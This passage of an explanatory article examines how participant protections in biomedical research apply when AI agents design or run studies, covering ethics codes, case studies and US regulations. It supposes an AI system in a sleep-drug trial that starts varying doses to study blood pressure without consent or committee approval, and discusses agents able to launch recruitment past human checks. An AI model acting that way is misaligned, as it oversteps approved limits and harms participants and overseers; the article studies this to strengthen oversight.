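# Protecting human participants in biomedical studies that AI systems design or run

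## How research on people is kept in check, and what changes when AI directs it

Biomedical research on people tests drugs, devices and procedures on volunteers to improve treatment for later patients. Laboratory and animal experiments come first, but a compound that works in mice may fail or cause harm in people, and someone has to be among the first to take it. Since the Second World War, doctors, judges and governments have developed protections for participants. Participants must normally agree to take part. An ethics committee independent of the researchers, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve the study before it starts. In many trials, an outside board monitors the results, and rules set in advance can end the study early.

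These arrangements rely on people to plan and run the study. In an AI-directed study, however, an AI system makes at least one kind of decision about participants, such as which of two drugs the next patient receives or whether to raise tonight's dose, without a person deciding each case. How well each safeguard still protects participants depends on what it was meant to do.

### Participants as the means

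Research protections address a conflict between the interests of participants and the benefit to others. That conflict was already present in 1747, when James Lind, surgeon on HMS Salisbury, ran what may have been the first modern clinical trial. He chose twelve sailors with scurvy, as alike as he could find, and gave each pair a different remedy. The two men who ate oranges and lemons were fit for duty within a week. Lind thought sea water was a bad idea, but he gave it to another pair for comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* asks whether he sacrificed these two patients for the benefit of others.

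*What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) states that research aims at general knowledge and that participants are the means of getting it. Modern methods make this harder to ignore. Investigators now assign treatments at random so that their own choices can't explain the result, but a doctor who did the same in an ordinary consultation would be guilty of malpractice. Investigators often try a new drug first in healthy volunteers (phase 1), who run some risk and can expect essentially no medical benefit. Even a large, late trial of a promising drug (phase 3) usually includes blood draws or scans done only to collect data.

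Codes of research ethics let investigators seek the study design with the highest expected knowledge, but only among designs that meet certain conditions: the participants have agreed, an independent committee has approved, and the risks stay within what that committee accepts. A design that fails any condition is excluded, however much it would teach. A planner could instead give expected harm to participants a weight, subtract it from expected knowledge, and choose the design with the highest result. Under that method, enough knowledge would outweigh any given harm, and in medicine that much knowledge is easy to find, because the participants may number in the hundreds and the future patients in the millions.

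The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, sets out the principle that the pursuit of knowledge "can never take precedence over the rights and interests" of the people studied. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* (Różyńska, 2021) describes a challenge from Gert Helgesson and Stefan Eriksson, who considered five possible readings of the principle, found each one implausible, redundant or inconsistent with the rest of the codes, and called it "a vacuous figure of speech". Its defenders must explain why the same codes permit studies that offer participants no benefit, even some participants who cannot consent. Różyńska answers that the principle has three functions. It requires committees to identify participants' interests and weigh them separately, forbids unacceptable risk and the use of people as mere instruments,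 and requires doubtful provisions to be read in the participant's favour.

The critics are right that research oversight involves weighing. An ethics committee has to ask whether the knowledge is worth the risk, and US regulations set no clear ceiling on the risk that a competent adult may accept. But the committee decides before anyone enrols and has no stake in the result. The people seeking the result cannot make that decision themselves, and a good balance of risk and benefit does not excuse a failure to obtain consent. These limits matter a good deal when software optimizes for the result, because a program that counts a breach of consent as a penalty in its score will commit the breach whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

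### Where the rules came from

The judges who tried Nazi physicians after World War II set out ten conditions for permissible experiments, which became *The Nuremberg Code* (1947). The first is voluntary consent. The person must have the legal capacity to consent, must choose without force, fraud or pressure, and must know enough about the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and methods to make an informed decision. A later condition requires the scientist in charge to end the experiment if continuing is likely to injure or kill the participant.

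The Nuremberg Code did not require independent approval of research, although recent history suggested that this mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Germany had had research guidelines since 1931, which prohibited much of what the camp doctors did and were still legally in force at the time. Read strictly, the code also ruled out research on anyone unable to consent, which would have left children and people with dementia with untested medicines.

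The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 to repair these defects, and has revised it many times since. The declaration lets a representative give permission for someone who cannot, and it makes research conditional on review by an independent committee. The 1975 revision added the principle that participants come before science, and the current version, from 2024, keeps it. The 2024 version uses "participants" where earlier versions used "subjects", and it requires that committees have the power to suspend a study already under way.

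Ethics codes did not stop reputable researchers from doing questionable studies. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthesiologist at Harvard, described 22 such studies that he considered unethical or questionably ethical. Colleagues had already attacked him for raising the matter in public and for presenting such work as common. *Public Health Classics* recounts that the Journal of the American Medical Association rejected an earlier draft before the New England Journal of Medicine published the paper. Beecher relied on two safeguards, informed consent and a conscientious, responsible investigator, and thought the investigator was the more reliable. That is an odd conclusion to draw from 22 failures by investigators, but not a foolish one, because no one else was present to protect the participants.

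Public anger in 1972 over the Tuskegee syphilis study led to a US national commission, whose statement of principles, *The Belmont Report* (1979), still underlies American regulations. The report sets out three principles: respect for persons, which means letting people decide for themselves and giving extra protection to those who cannot; beneficence, which means avoiding harm and securing benefit; and justice, which means distributing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. It also distinguishes practice, which aims only to benefit the individual patient, from research, which tests a hypothesis to produce general knowledge. Under the report, any activity with an element of research should be reviewed.

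Emanuel and colleagues observed that many of these documents answered a particular scandal and so left things out. The Nuremberg judges, for one, wrote nothing about the fair selection of participants. Their own list has seven principles, in the order in which they arise in the life of a study:

1. Value: the study could improve health or add important knowledge, and its results will reach other people.
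2. Scientific validity: the design can answer the question. A trial too small to do so exposes people to risk for nothing.
3. Fair selection: scientific aims determine who takes part, and investigators do not pick people because they are convenient or poorly placed to refuse.
4. A favourable balance of risk and benefit: the planners have reduced the risks, and what remains is in proportion to the benefit for participants and society.
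5. Independent review: people unaffiliated with the study examine it and can approve it, amend it or end it.
6. Informed consent.
7. Respect for participants: they can withdraw, their data stay confidential, they learn of new risks and of the results, and somebody looks after their welfare throughout.

Emanuel and colleagues hold that a study is ethical if it meets all seven requirements, and that consent alone is never enough. The list has become standard, but some ethicists object that it requires researchers not to exploit participants without also requiring them to put each person's medical interest first, as a doctor does with patients.

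### Consent, equipoise, monitoring boards and stopping rules

The Belmont Report divides informed consent into three elements: information, comprehension and voluntariness. It suggests that the usual medical standard of disclosure is not enough, because a volunteer takes on risks that her own care does not require and may want to know more about them than a patient would. It proposes asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know to decide. Consent covers the study as described, and the participant can withdraw it at any time.

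Clinical equipoise is unresolved disagreement among experts about which of the compared treatments is better. Benjamin Freedman introduced the idea in 1987 to explain how a doctor could ethically let chance choose a patient's treatment. If the evidence favours neither treatment, and nothing better is available outside the trial, the patient loses nothing by random assignment. An individual doctor's hunch does not destroy equipoise, so Lind's low opinion of sea water as a scurvy treatment would not have done so while the profession disagreed. Critics reply that a patient with a weak liver, for example, may have good reason to prefer one treatment even when the experts as a body are undecided.

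A data monitoring board (also called a DMC or DSMB) is an independent group that reviews results while a trial is still running. In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. This keeps their expectations from biasing the measurements, but it also means they couldn't tell if one drug was killing people. The board therefore looks at unblinded data, which show who received which treatment. It only advises the sponsor. Under the definition in ACRP's *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025), a guide from an association of clinical research professionals, the board recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial.

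A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a trial pauses or ends early. It is usually applied at an interim analysis, a planned review of the results before the trial is complete. A rule might end a trial at the halfway point if the gap in deaths between two groups is so wide that equally good drugs would produce it less than once in a thousand trials. Other rules apply when a trial is harming participants or has no real chance of producing an answer. The condition has to be set before anyone sees the data because people who have seen promising results can nearly always find a reason to continue the trial or to declare it a success.

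### An ordinary drug trial, and who can refuse

In an imaginary phase 3 trial, a company plans to treat 2,000 patients at 40 hospitals for three years to find out whether its new heart failure drug prevents more deaths than the standard one. The company is the sponsor, the organisation that initiates the study and answers for it as a whole. Its staff write the protocol, the binding plan that sets who may enter, the doses, the main outcome, the number of patients, and the timing and method of every analysis. They follow an international standard, Good Clinical Practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the latest version as final guidance in September 2025. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) already treats an inadequately designed trial as unethical, since it may endanger participants and waste their efforts on unreliable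 results.

The company's own statisticians and doctors can object while the protocol is still a draft, and outsiders can object after that. In the United States, the FDA has 30 days to raise objections before the first patient receives a new drug, and it can put the trial on hold then or later. An ethics committee reads the protocol and the consent form and may approve them, demand changes or turn the study down. At each hospital, an investigator has to agree to take on the trial. The investigator is by definition a person, usually a physician, who is responsible for the trial at that site. She may decline because she thinks her patients would do better on the standard drug, and if she accepts, she could lose her medical licence over how she runs it.

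Each patient then hears what the trial involves and can refuse, or agree and withdraw later, without giving a reason. The investigator can also turn away a willing patient who does not meet the entry criteria or does not seem to have understood. A computer draws the treatment from a random sequence only after these steps.

Over the next three years some patients drop out, as they are entitled to. An investigator who is worried about a patient takes them off the study drug and, in an emergency, breaks the code to find out which drug it was. If a participant dies, comes close to dying, goes into hospital or suffers lasting disability, the investigator reports it to the sponsor as a serious adverse event, whatever the cause. At each interim analysis the monitoring board compares the two groups and may recommend ending the trial. The sponsor decides whether to do so, but the regulator and the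 ethics committee can also halt the trial without the sponsor's agreement.

When the last patient has finished, statisticians lock the database, find out which patients received which treatment, and run the analysis the protocol specified before anyone knew the results. If the company then prefers a different measure of success, the regulator can disregard it and refuse to approve the drug. Refusal comes too late to protect the participants, but it removes much of the reward for having skipped safeguards.

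Other refusals do not appear in any protocol. A nurse might send a frightened man home to think again because he was about to sign the consent form to please his daughter. A pharmacist might query a dose that looks wrong. They can step in because their jobs involve handing over the form or the tablets in person, though no regulation lists them as a safeguard.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

A trial can test an AI product without being directed by AI. In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026), fourteen experts worked out how the seven principles apply to a trial of software that screens young people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist present. They agreed that the trial should compare the software with an ophthalmologist and establish how the risks differ across populations. They split evenly over whether evaluating AI differs much from evaluating any other intervention.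 The split is understandable because the software in that trial takes the place of a drug, while people still enrol the participants and can stop the trial. The resemblance to an ordinary trial weakens when software replaces the investigator or sponsor. American regulators also regard the wider subject as unsettled. The federal Office for Human Research Protections devoted part of a workshop, *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), to the difficulty of applying the Belmont principles to research that involves AI.

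AI involvement in a study comes in four degrees. At the lowest, an AI system drafts the protocol, the consent form and the analysis plan. People sign these documents and make every decision about participants, so the study is not yet AI-directed. But AI drafting weakens the assumption that a review committee can question someone about the study's design. A committee that wonders why the protocol excludes patients over 75, or why the first safety check comes only after the fortieth patient, asks the investigator and learns a good deal from how she answers. If the number came from a language model and nobody thought about it, she can only supply a reason afterwards. The model will also generate a fluent explanation, but it may have had nothing to do with the choice.

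At the second degree, the system assigns or adjusts treatment within fixed rules. The established example is response-adaptive randomisation, in which the odds of the random draw shift during the trial towards the treatment that is doing better. Suppose 14 of the first 20 patients on one drug recover, and 10 of the first 20 on the other. A rule that starts with no preference and matches the odds to the current probability that each drug is the better one would send about nine in ten of the next patients to the drug with 14 recoveries. Yet two equally good drugs would show a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in four. Adaptive randomisation strains the assumption that the protocol is fixed. Although the rule is fixed, the committee cannot tell from it who will get which treatment, so it has to approve a range of choices that the algorithm may make without a new review.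 Statisticians have run adaptive trials for decades, so the existing system is better prepared for this degree than for the others.

When AI runs a study, an agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools) searches medical records for candidates, answers their questions, schedules doses, sorts reports of side effects and sends instructions to clinics. When people do this work, their pace limits how many participants join between safety reviews, a protection that no one had to write into the rules. A trial that enrols ten people a week would add 260 between two half-yearly meetings of its monitoring board. In a study that reaches people through their phones, an agent that enrols ten an hour around the clock would add more than 43,000.

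The agent also takes over the work of the nurse and the pharmacist, so they no longer have the chance to object. The conscientious investigator, whom Beecher considered the more reliable safeguard, now answers for thousands of actions she did not see. She can still lose her licence, but neither that threat nor the prospect of disgrace restrains the software. Conscientious investigators were already scarce in Beecher's 22 studies, however, and a program can check every blood result within minutes and stop dosing at a set threshold, where a hopeful doctor might explain the result away. It can do this only for dangers that someone has specified.

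At the highest degree, the system chooses the question and the next experiment, and all four assumptions fail at once. The Belmont commissioners could assume that research comes with a formal protocol, which sets out an objective and procedures for reaching it. The committee approves that protocol, and the participants agree to it. But a system running a trial of a sleeping drug might detect in March that the drug also lowers blood pressure, and in April begin varying the doses to find out by how much. Even if every dose is within the safe limits, the participants agreed to a study of sleep, the committee judged the value and risks of that study, and the monitoring board is comparing hours slept. The system has started a study of blood pressure without first putting it to anyone who could have refused it, and the investigator may learn of the change from a summary.

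## Establishing what the AI system will do in the study

Anyone who has to approve a study that uses AI, or judge later whether people oversaw it properly, needs to find out which decisions the software makes. A sponsor can truthfully say that AI "supports" a study whether the software formats the consent forms or picks the doses. The four degrees of AI involvement are a starting point, but one study can mix them. For example, software might draft the protocol for people to sign, leave the doses to doctors, and answer participants' questions at night with nobody monitoring it.

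The way to establish the AI system's role is to list every decision that affects participants and record who or what proposes it, approves it and carries it out, and whether anyone can undo it. It helps to follow one participant through the study, asking how she was identified, who decided she was eligible, what sets her dose, and who reads the message if she reports chest pain at three in the morning.

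The approval column should give the name or role of a person who can say no, or "nobody" if there is no such person. Developers often have a second program check the first. It may catch many mistakes, but it doesn't count as an approver because a regulator can't hold it accountable, and the same company usually runs both programs. The column on undoing should show whether the effect on the participant can be reversed. Staff can correct a wrong database entry, but they can't take back a tablet that someone has swallowed, or the six hours a message waited because software had marked it as routine. Sorting messages can therefore affect participants in ways that can't be undone, even though it looks like clerical work.

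### Three psychology studies by Explore Science

The fullest public example of agents doing research on people comes from Explore Science, a company in Brisbane. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of more than 50 agents built on publicly available models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. A master agent assigns the work. Some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, which the system then ranks in a tournament. Others write the method, calculate how many participants the study needs, and draft a preregistration, which is a record of the hypotheses and planned analyses made before any data are collected. An implementation agent sets up the study on Prolific, a website that recruits paid volunteers. Other agents then clean and analyse the data, draw the figures and write the paper.

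Study 1 tested whether people who remember precisely what they have just seen are also better at rotating objects in their minds, and found no correlation. Study 2 tested whether people with vivid mental images are more swayed by what they saw a moment earlier, and found that they were not. Study 3 looked for a link between the precision of visual memory and broader spatial reasoning, and found negligible relationships. Each project took about 17 hours of processing, not counting data collection, and cost about $114 in computing. The step that set up recruitment ran for 30 seconds and cost eight cents. Payments to the 288 participants came to about $4,500.

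The list for these studies looks like this:

| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Who carries it out | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks participants do, and the consent page | Researchers | Ethics committee | Researchers supply a finished web page | Yes, until someone takes part |
| The hypothesis | Agents | Other agents | Agents | Yes |
| How many people to recruit, and who qualifies | Agents | Researchers, when they check the draft | Agents enter the settings on Prolific | Yes, until recruitment opens |
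| Opening recruitment | Agents prepare a draft | Researchers | Researchers, by hand | They can stop it, but those who took part have taken part |
| Whose data to exclude, and how to analyse the rest | Agents | Other agents | Agents | Yes, because the raw data remain |
| Whether to run a follow-up experiment | Agents | Open | Open | Yes, until recruitment opens |

Wehr and colleagues write in their summary that the system "autonomously designed and executed" the studies. The table, drawn entirely from the same paper, shows that people did part of this work. They chose the memory task, the rotation task and the questionnaire, and they opened recruitment. An overseer who read only the summary would have overestimated how much freedom the agents had, and with another system could just as easily underestimate it.

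Three safeguards protected the participants. First, the ethics approval covered only the named tasks. This was the strongest safeguard because it did not depend on the agents being right. Even if their hypothesis was poor, the worst a participant could face was a tedious session of memory tests. Second, a person had to launch the study manually. The software could have published it with a single call to Prolific's interface, and Wehr and colleagues describe the human step as "not technically necessary", but they added it so that someone would check the settings before anyone joined. Third, two experimenters monitored messages from participants throughout data collection.

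Nearly all of the paper's safety section concerns the computers. It covers time limits for runaway code, storage caps, checks for malicious software packages, and logs. These measures are sensible, but none would help a participant who felt unwell. When a sponsor reports that its system has "multiple layers of safety", the overseer has to ask what each layer protects.

In a medical study, the last row of the table would worry a committee most. After each experiment, an agent judges whether the evidence is conclusive and can send the work back to the agents that write methods for another round. In this case, a person had to launch the experiment manually and so would have noticed a second one. Without a manual launch, the design doesn't require the system to ask a person before it tries something else on new people.

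### Who checked the number of participants

The agents calculated a sample size for each study: 288 people for Study 1, 120 for Study 2 and 566 for Study 3. All three studies then used the 288 people recruited for the first. One person produced no data and ten did not finish, which left 277.

For Study 2 that was more than enough. Study 3 had 277 people, less than half the 566 its protocol called for. If the sample size was calculated to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, 277 people would have lowered that chance to about 50%. The shortfall matters when the finding is that a relationship is negligible, because a small study can easily miss a weak one. Wehr and colleagues state the numbers openly, but in their account of the recruitment they don't explain who decided to go ahead with the smaller group or why. The reason may be money, since 566 people would have cost about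 $8,800 at the same rate of pay.

No one was harmed, because reanalysing existing data exposes nobody to anything new. In a drug trial, either mismatch would be serious. Recruiting 288 patients when 120 would do puts 168 people at risk unnecessarily, and recruiting 277 when the question needs 566 puts all of them at risk for an answer that may be worthless. Even if a design passes every check on paper, the study that takes place can differ from it. The list therefore needs a row for departures from the protocol, with a person's name in the approval column.

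The system had its own review agents, including one that checked the research plan, corrected problems and revised the sample size if necessary. To test what these agents contribute, the team removed them from one stage of a study at a time, running the study three times for each of four stages. Without review of the method, the analysis or the writing, one of the three runs failed completely. In other runs, leaving out the analysis reviewer led to much smaller samples and unsuitable statistics.

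Yet human experts who read the finished papers found errors that had passed every automated check. Study 2 treated two perfectly correlated measures as independent and gave different numbers of participants in different sections. Study 3 gave a threshold of 70% in its preregistration but 65% in its analysis. Wehr and colleagues found that an early mistake in the question or method tends to survive later rounds of checking, because agents build on it instead of challenging it. They recommend involving human experts at the earliest stages, where a correction has the most effect, instead of the usual arrangement in which a person reads the result after the software has done the work.

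The team also reran one study five times from the same research question. The broad conclusions agreed, but the analyses differed considerably. A committee therefore has to approve each protocol separately rather than approve the system on the strength of one good protocol.

### What the system could do if a control failed

Explore Science's agents had permission to prepare a study, but they also had the technical means to launch one. *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes nominal autonomy, the actions in the planned workflow, from effective autonomy, everything the system could plausibly do with its tools, passwords and network connections if a control failed. It argues that the risk rating should rest on effective autonomy. For the decision list, this means asking who holds the password that opens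 recruitment or releases a dose. If the agent holds it, "carried out by researchers" describes only usual practice, which could lapse when staff are busy.

The framework comes from staff at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, the trial contractor IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine, who drew on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts. It starts from a ladder of ten steps. Software on step 1 looks things up. On step 5 it makes recommendations that a person may reject, and on step 7 it carries out actions that people have approved in advance. From step 8 it plans its own route to a goal, and on step 10 it changes its own rules as it learns. The assessor multiplies the step by three other numbers:

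risk = step × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

Reversibility and transparency each range from 1 (easily reversed or fully traceable) to 1.5. Patient impact is 1 for no impact, 1.25 for indirect impact, 1.5 if the software affects who is eligible, and 3 if it directly affects care or safety. A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 moderate, 10 to 20 high, 20 to 35 very high, and anything above 35 critical.

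Software that recommends doses for a doctor to confirm is traceable, and the doctor can ignore its recommendations, so it scores 5 × 1 × 1 × 3 = 15, which is high. Burugupalli and colleagues give the example of a system that plans and runs analyses of medical records and has no contact with participants. It scores 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10, which is also high. These two systems should not be in the same class, and VITAL corrects for this with minimum ratings. Software that directly affects care is always rated at least very high, and it is rated critical from step 7 upwards. An agent that set doses itself, with effects that are hard to reverse, would score 7 × 1.5 × 1 × 3 = 31.5. That score is very high, but the minimum rating raises it to critical.

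The minimum ratings are more useful to an overseer than the formula. Burugupalli and colleagues call the multipliers illustrative and let each organisation set its own, so a sponsor with a deadline could change them to get a lower class. They tried the framework on four uses, including choosing hospitals and speeding up slow enrolment, but software did not treat anyone in any of them. They also acknowledge that no one has tested whether different assessors would reach the same rating.

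Two of VITAL's rules apply directly to the list. The assessor rates the risk before counting any human review, so a sponsor can't make a dangerous function look safe by adding a signature. And human oversight counts as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. Suppose an agent ranking hospitals for a trial correctly reads the protocol and retrieves each hospital's past enrolment, but loses the current staffing figures when one program passes its results to the next. The reviewer sees a plausible ranking and approves it. He had the authority and perhaps the time, but nothing on his screen showed that the figures were missing.

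Experts disagree about how risky some tasks are. *AI in Clinical Development* (2026), based on a January 2026 meeting of researchers, regulators and companies at the invitation of the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI), sorts uses into low, intermediate and high risk. It attributes slow adoption partly to validating low-risk tools too heavily, and it classes language-model searches of medical records for possible participants as low risk. Under VITAL, anything that bears on eligibility is at least high risk. The right category depends on what happens to the people the software does not pick. If a nurse checks every patient it flags, a wrong flag wastes a few minutes of her time. But nobody checks the patients it passes over, so those who were eligible never learn that they could have joined a trial.

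### Project Loom's simulated trial

Finding eligible patients also turned out to be the weak point in the broadest test of agents on trial work so far. In Project Loom, DCRI's innovation centre asked several technology companies' platforms to carry out a whole trial with people supervising. As Christoph Hornik, one of its leaders, explained in an interview with Proch (2026), in *i-Cubed Used End-To-End AI*, the agents worked through five phases:

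1. They wrote the study documents, including the consent form.
2. They prepared and reviewed the package for the ethics committee.
3. They searched health records for suitable participants.
4. They screened participants and answered their questions through a chatbot.
5. They transferred the data and wrote the final report.

The health records were synthetic and described invented patients. The team used a trial that Duke had already completed as a benchmark, so it could compare the agents' documents with those people had written. According to SCOPE365's *AI in Clinical Research* (2026), a summary of conference talks, the simulation took about 7.5 days of agent work, or 14 days including the human steps. Participants in the simulation found the voice agents that handled consent and data collection convenient and clear. The agents did less well with questions that were not in the script. This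 is a serious gap in a consent conversation, because a person's decision to join often depends on the answer to such a question.

Hornik told Proch that the platforms did well on documents and transferred data into the trial database with near-perfect accuracy. None of them identified the eligible patients in the synthetic records without human intervention. He also called it remarkable that the whole workflow ran from end to end, but it did so only because a person stepped in at patient selection, which decides who is exposed to the treatment. In the decision list, the eligibility row for Project Loom would have to record that the agents proposed patients and people corrected the selection.

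Judging eligibility is harder than transferring data. Moving a blood pressure reading from one field to another has one right answer, but eligibility might depend on whether a patient has "adequately controlled" diabetes, when one note mentions a missed clinic visit and another a new prescription. Models have improved quickly and may do better now. Still, Hornik said the results depended heavily on how each company had designed the workflow and trained its agents, not only on the underlying language model. An overseer therefore learns little about whether a system can pick the right patients from hearing that it uses the latest model.

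Few numbers are public. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *An End-to-End Agentic AI Platform to Automate Clinical Trials* (2026) announced a talk on the evaluation for October 9, 2026, but the team does not appear to have published a journal paper by early December. No error count accompanies the description "near-perfect," and the reported failure to find eligible patients comes without the number of patients the platforms missed or wrongly included. A committee considering one of these platforms should ask the company for both figures.

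### EmulatRx and designs drafted from old records

EmulatRx, a system from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, has the narrower job of helping to design trials, and does not run them. Weill Cornell's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* describes five agents with the roles of a research team. A "Trialist" reads past studies and outlines who should be eligible, which treatments to compare and what to measure. An "Informatician" turns that outline into a search of health records. A "Clinician" checks that the design makes medical sense, a "Statistician" estimates how the treatment might perform, and a "Supervisor" coordinates them.

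EmulatRx uses a method called target trial emulation. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run, then search existing records for patients who would have qualified. They group these patients by the treatment they actually received, start follow-up at the same point for each of them, and compare their outcomes. The team tried EmulatRx on de-identified records of patients with heart failure, septic shock, kidney injury, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease. The system reproduced many of the treatment effects that earlier trials had found, according to results published in Nature Communications on July 7, 2026.

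The obvious weakness is that nobody assigned these patients to treatments at random. If doctors gave a drug mostly to sicker patients, the drug will look worse than it is, and statistical adjustment helps only with recorded differences. The language models may also have been trained on reports of the original trials, which would make reproducing a published result an easier test than predicting an unpublished one. "We still need randomized controlled trials," said Fei Wang, the senior author, who hopes EmulatRx will make them more efficient and more likely to succeed.

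A trial based on an EmulatRx draft need not be AI-directed, but the list still needs rows for the draft. EmulatRx can flag that a treatment seems to help one group and endanger another, and a draft protocol might then leave out the second group. The exclusion could spare that group harm, but it rests on a pattern in records that were never meant for research, and it could deny older patients, for example, a drug that works. Somebody has to approve the exclusion, knowing that it came from those records and not from an experiment.

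Researchers can follow the exchanges between EmulatRx's agents, pause them and correct a decision, and the system learns from the corrections. That ought to make it more accurate, but it also means the version a university tested in spring may differ from the one that drafts a protocol in autumn. The list should therefore record which version did the work and who decides when to test it again.

### What agents have done with real patients

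No study published in 2026 appears to describe an AI agent operating a treatment trial with real patients. Simpler algorithms have made decisions about people in trials. In the Oralytics dental trial, a learning algorithm decided whether to send participants messages about brushing their teeth. Agents have worked with patients mostly before a trial begins, by looking for people who might join. Slides from a March 2025 talk, which DCRI (2025) hosts, describe a careful comparison in which researchers placed a language model inside an active heart failure trial and compared its eligibility judgments with those of the study staff, criterion by criterion. This is better evidence about safety than a test on invented cases, because real records are untidy and an error would have affected someone.

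Synthetic cases are a reasonable place to start because nobody can come to harm. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* tested software on imaginary patients with advanced pancreatic cancer who were candidates for an early drug trial. A language model had written the cases, so under US rules the work did not need an ethics committee's approval. But the developers defined the right answers by the same protocol rules they had built into the software, so a high score shows that the software follows its rules, not that the rules work on a real patient's file.

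Claims from companies need separate treatment, even when they involve real patients. Massive Bio, which matches cancer patients to trials, announced a prospective study of 3,804 patients in which its agents worked four times faster than conventional methods. An overseer can learn little from matching speed about how many matches were wrong or how many patients joined a trial. Other claims come without a study. HLTH (2026), for example, repeated a statement by the company ConcertAI that its agents shorten trials by 10 to 20 months. The Regenstrief Institute, which is testing a screening tool in working cancer clinics in Indiana, explains that neither vendors' claims nor studies of old records show how a tool behaves once busy clinicians depend on it.

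News about "agents in clinical trials" can also be about trials that people run in the ordinary way to test an AI product, like the eye-screening trial. Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*, for example, is about tests of agents meant to help care for people with heart failure.

Vendors of trial software have reason to exaggerate how autonomous their AI agents are, which makes them more credible when they describe that autonomy as limited. Venu Mallarapu of eClinical Solutions told Buntz (2026), in *As the dream of the autonomous clinical trial dawns*, that he knew of no customer whose agents both processed trial data and made decisions without a person. In his words, "agent proposes and human disposes". Pamela Tenaerts, the chief medical officer of Medable, said that most of what its agent does is not autonomous. But in a survey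 of 200 industry decision-makers that Buntz also reports, only 63% said their organisations required human oversight of AI.

Even where a person approves every action, that approval may be a weak safeguard. Mallarapu described a tool that converts trial data into a standard format and displays a confidence level for each conversion, so that reviewers can decide how long to spend checking it. This uses reviewers' attention efficiently if the tool seldom assigns high confidence to a wrong conversion, but serious errors with high confidence levels will get the least scrutiny. DCRI's experts concluded that people cannot review every output at scale. They suggested that people review the riskier and less certain outputs while supervisory agents monitor the rest, and acknowledged that those agents would also need testing.

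Companies promote the same tools as a way for each person to do more work. A Medable executive told R&D World that with agents he could handle 100 trial sites instead of 10. If his hours stay the same, each site gets a tenth as much of his attention as before. Mallarapu's company logs what triggered an agent, the agent's version, the data it used, and the human reviewer's decision, with the reason and time. An overseer can ask for that log and use the times to estimate how long reviewers spend on each decision. A reviewer who approved 400 eligibility decisions in an hour, for example, spent an average of nine seconds on each patient.

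## Deciding which rules apply and who is responsible

Once the list of decisions is complete, an overseer can work out which laws govern the study and who is responsible for it. American law has two sets of rules, and a study can fall under both, one or neither. Federal agencies apply the Common Rule (45 CFR 46) to research they fund or conduct. The FDA has separate rules for consent, ethics committees, new drugs and medical devices (21 CFR 50, 56, 312 and 812). Neither set has a provision on AI agents, so which rules apply and who is responsible depend on how well older definitions fit them.

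### The tests in American law

An overseer first decides whether the project is research. The Common Rule, as reproduced in the University of Portland's *What is meant by research?*, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A doctor who tries a second drug because the first one failed is not doing research. This line is harder to draw for software because the same program can treat patients and learn from them. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which used to advise the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), offered a workable distinction in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). Under this distinction, fitting an algorithm that will only run on the original dataset may not be research, but building one for other patients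 is, just as developing a new blood test would be.

The regulatory term for a participant is "human subject." HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines this as "a living individual about whom an investigator" obtains information by intervening or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses or generates. An agent that messages patients or changes their doses is plainly intervening. Whoever set the agent to work obtains the information through it, as a nurse does with an automatic blood pressure cuff, so a sponsor would have a weak argument that no investigator obtained anything because software did the work.

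The Common Rule applies only to research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal agency that has adopted the policy, according to *To what does this policy apply?*, the Social Security Administration's copy of the clause.

The FDA's rules depend on the product being tested, regardless of who funds the study. Part 312 of its regulations, published in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, counts giving someone a drug as an experiment unless a doctor is using a marketed drug in ordinary care. A sponsor normally needs an FDA application in effect before it starts an experiment. A study of a drug already on sale can be exempt if, among other conditions, an ethics committee has approved it, the results are not meant to support a new use of the drug, and the dose and choice of patients do not significantly raise the risk. Adaptive software could break those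 conditions without anyone noticing. For example, if an AI agent testing an approved sleeping drug moves to a riskier dose, the sponsor may be running an unauthorised trial without intending to.

The software may need its own assessment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) document *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (an executive order has federal agencies use "super intelligence" to mean AI) explains that software intended for diagnosing or treating disease can be a medical device, and a study of whether it works is then a device investigation. Scheduling software is not a device. Software that advises doctors can also fall outside the definition, but only if, among other conditions, the doctor can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely on it. An agent that sends doses straight to patients fails that condition. A trial in which a new agent sets doses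 of a new drug can therefore be both a drug investigation and a device investigation.

The requirements under the device rules then depend on risk. Under eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, a device that is meant to treat disease and could seriously harm someone needs FDA approval before the study begins. For other devices, the sponsor explains to an ethics committee why the risk is not significant, and the committee's approval is normally enough. If the committee accepts a weak explanation, the study can begin without the FDA reviewing the software.

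### Why records without names can still count

Much AI research uses de-identified data, meaning records without names, addresses or other identifying details. Research that uses only such records usually falls outside the Common Rule, because the rule covers records mainly to protect privacy, and there is little risk to privacy when researchers can't tell whose records they are reading.

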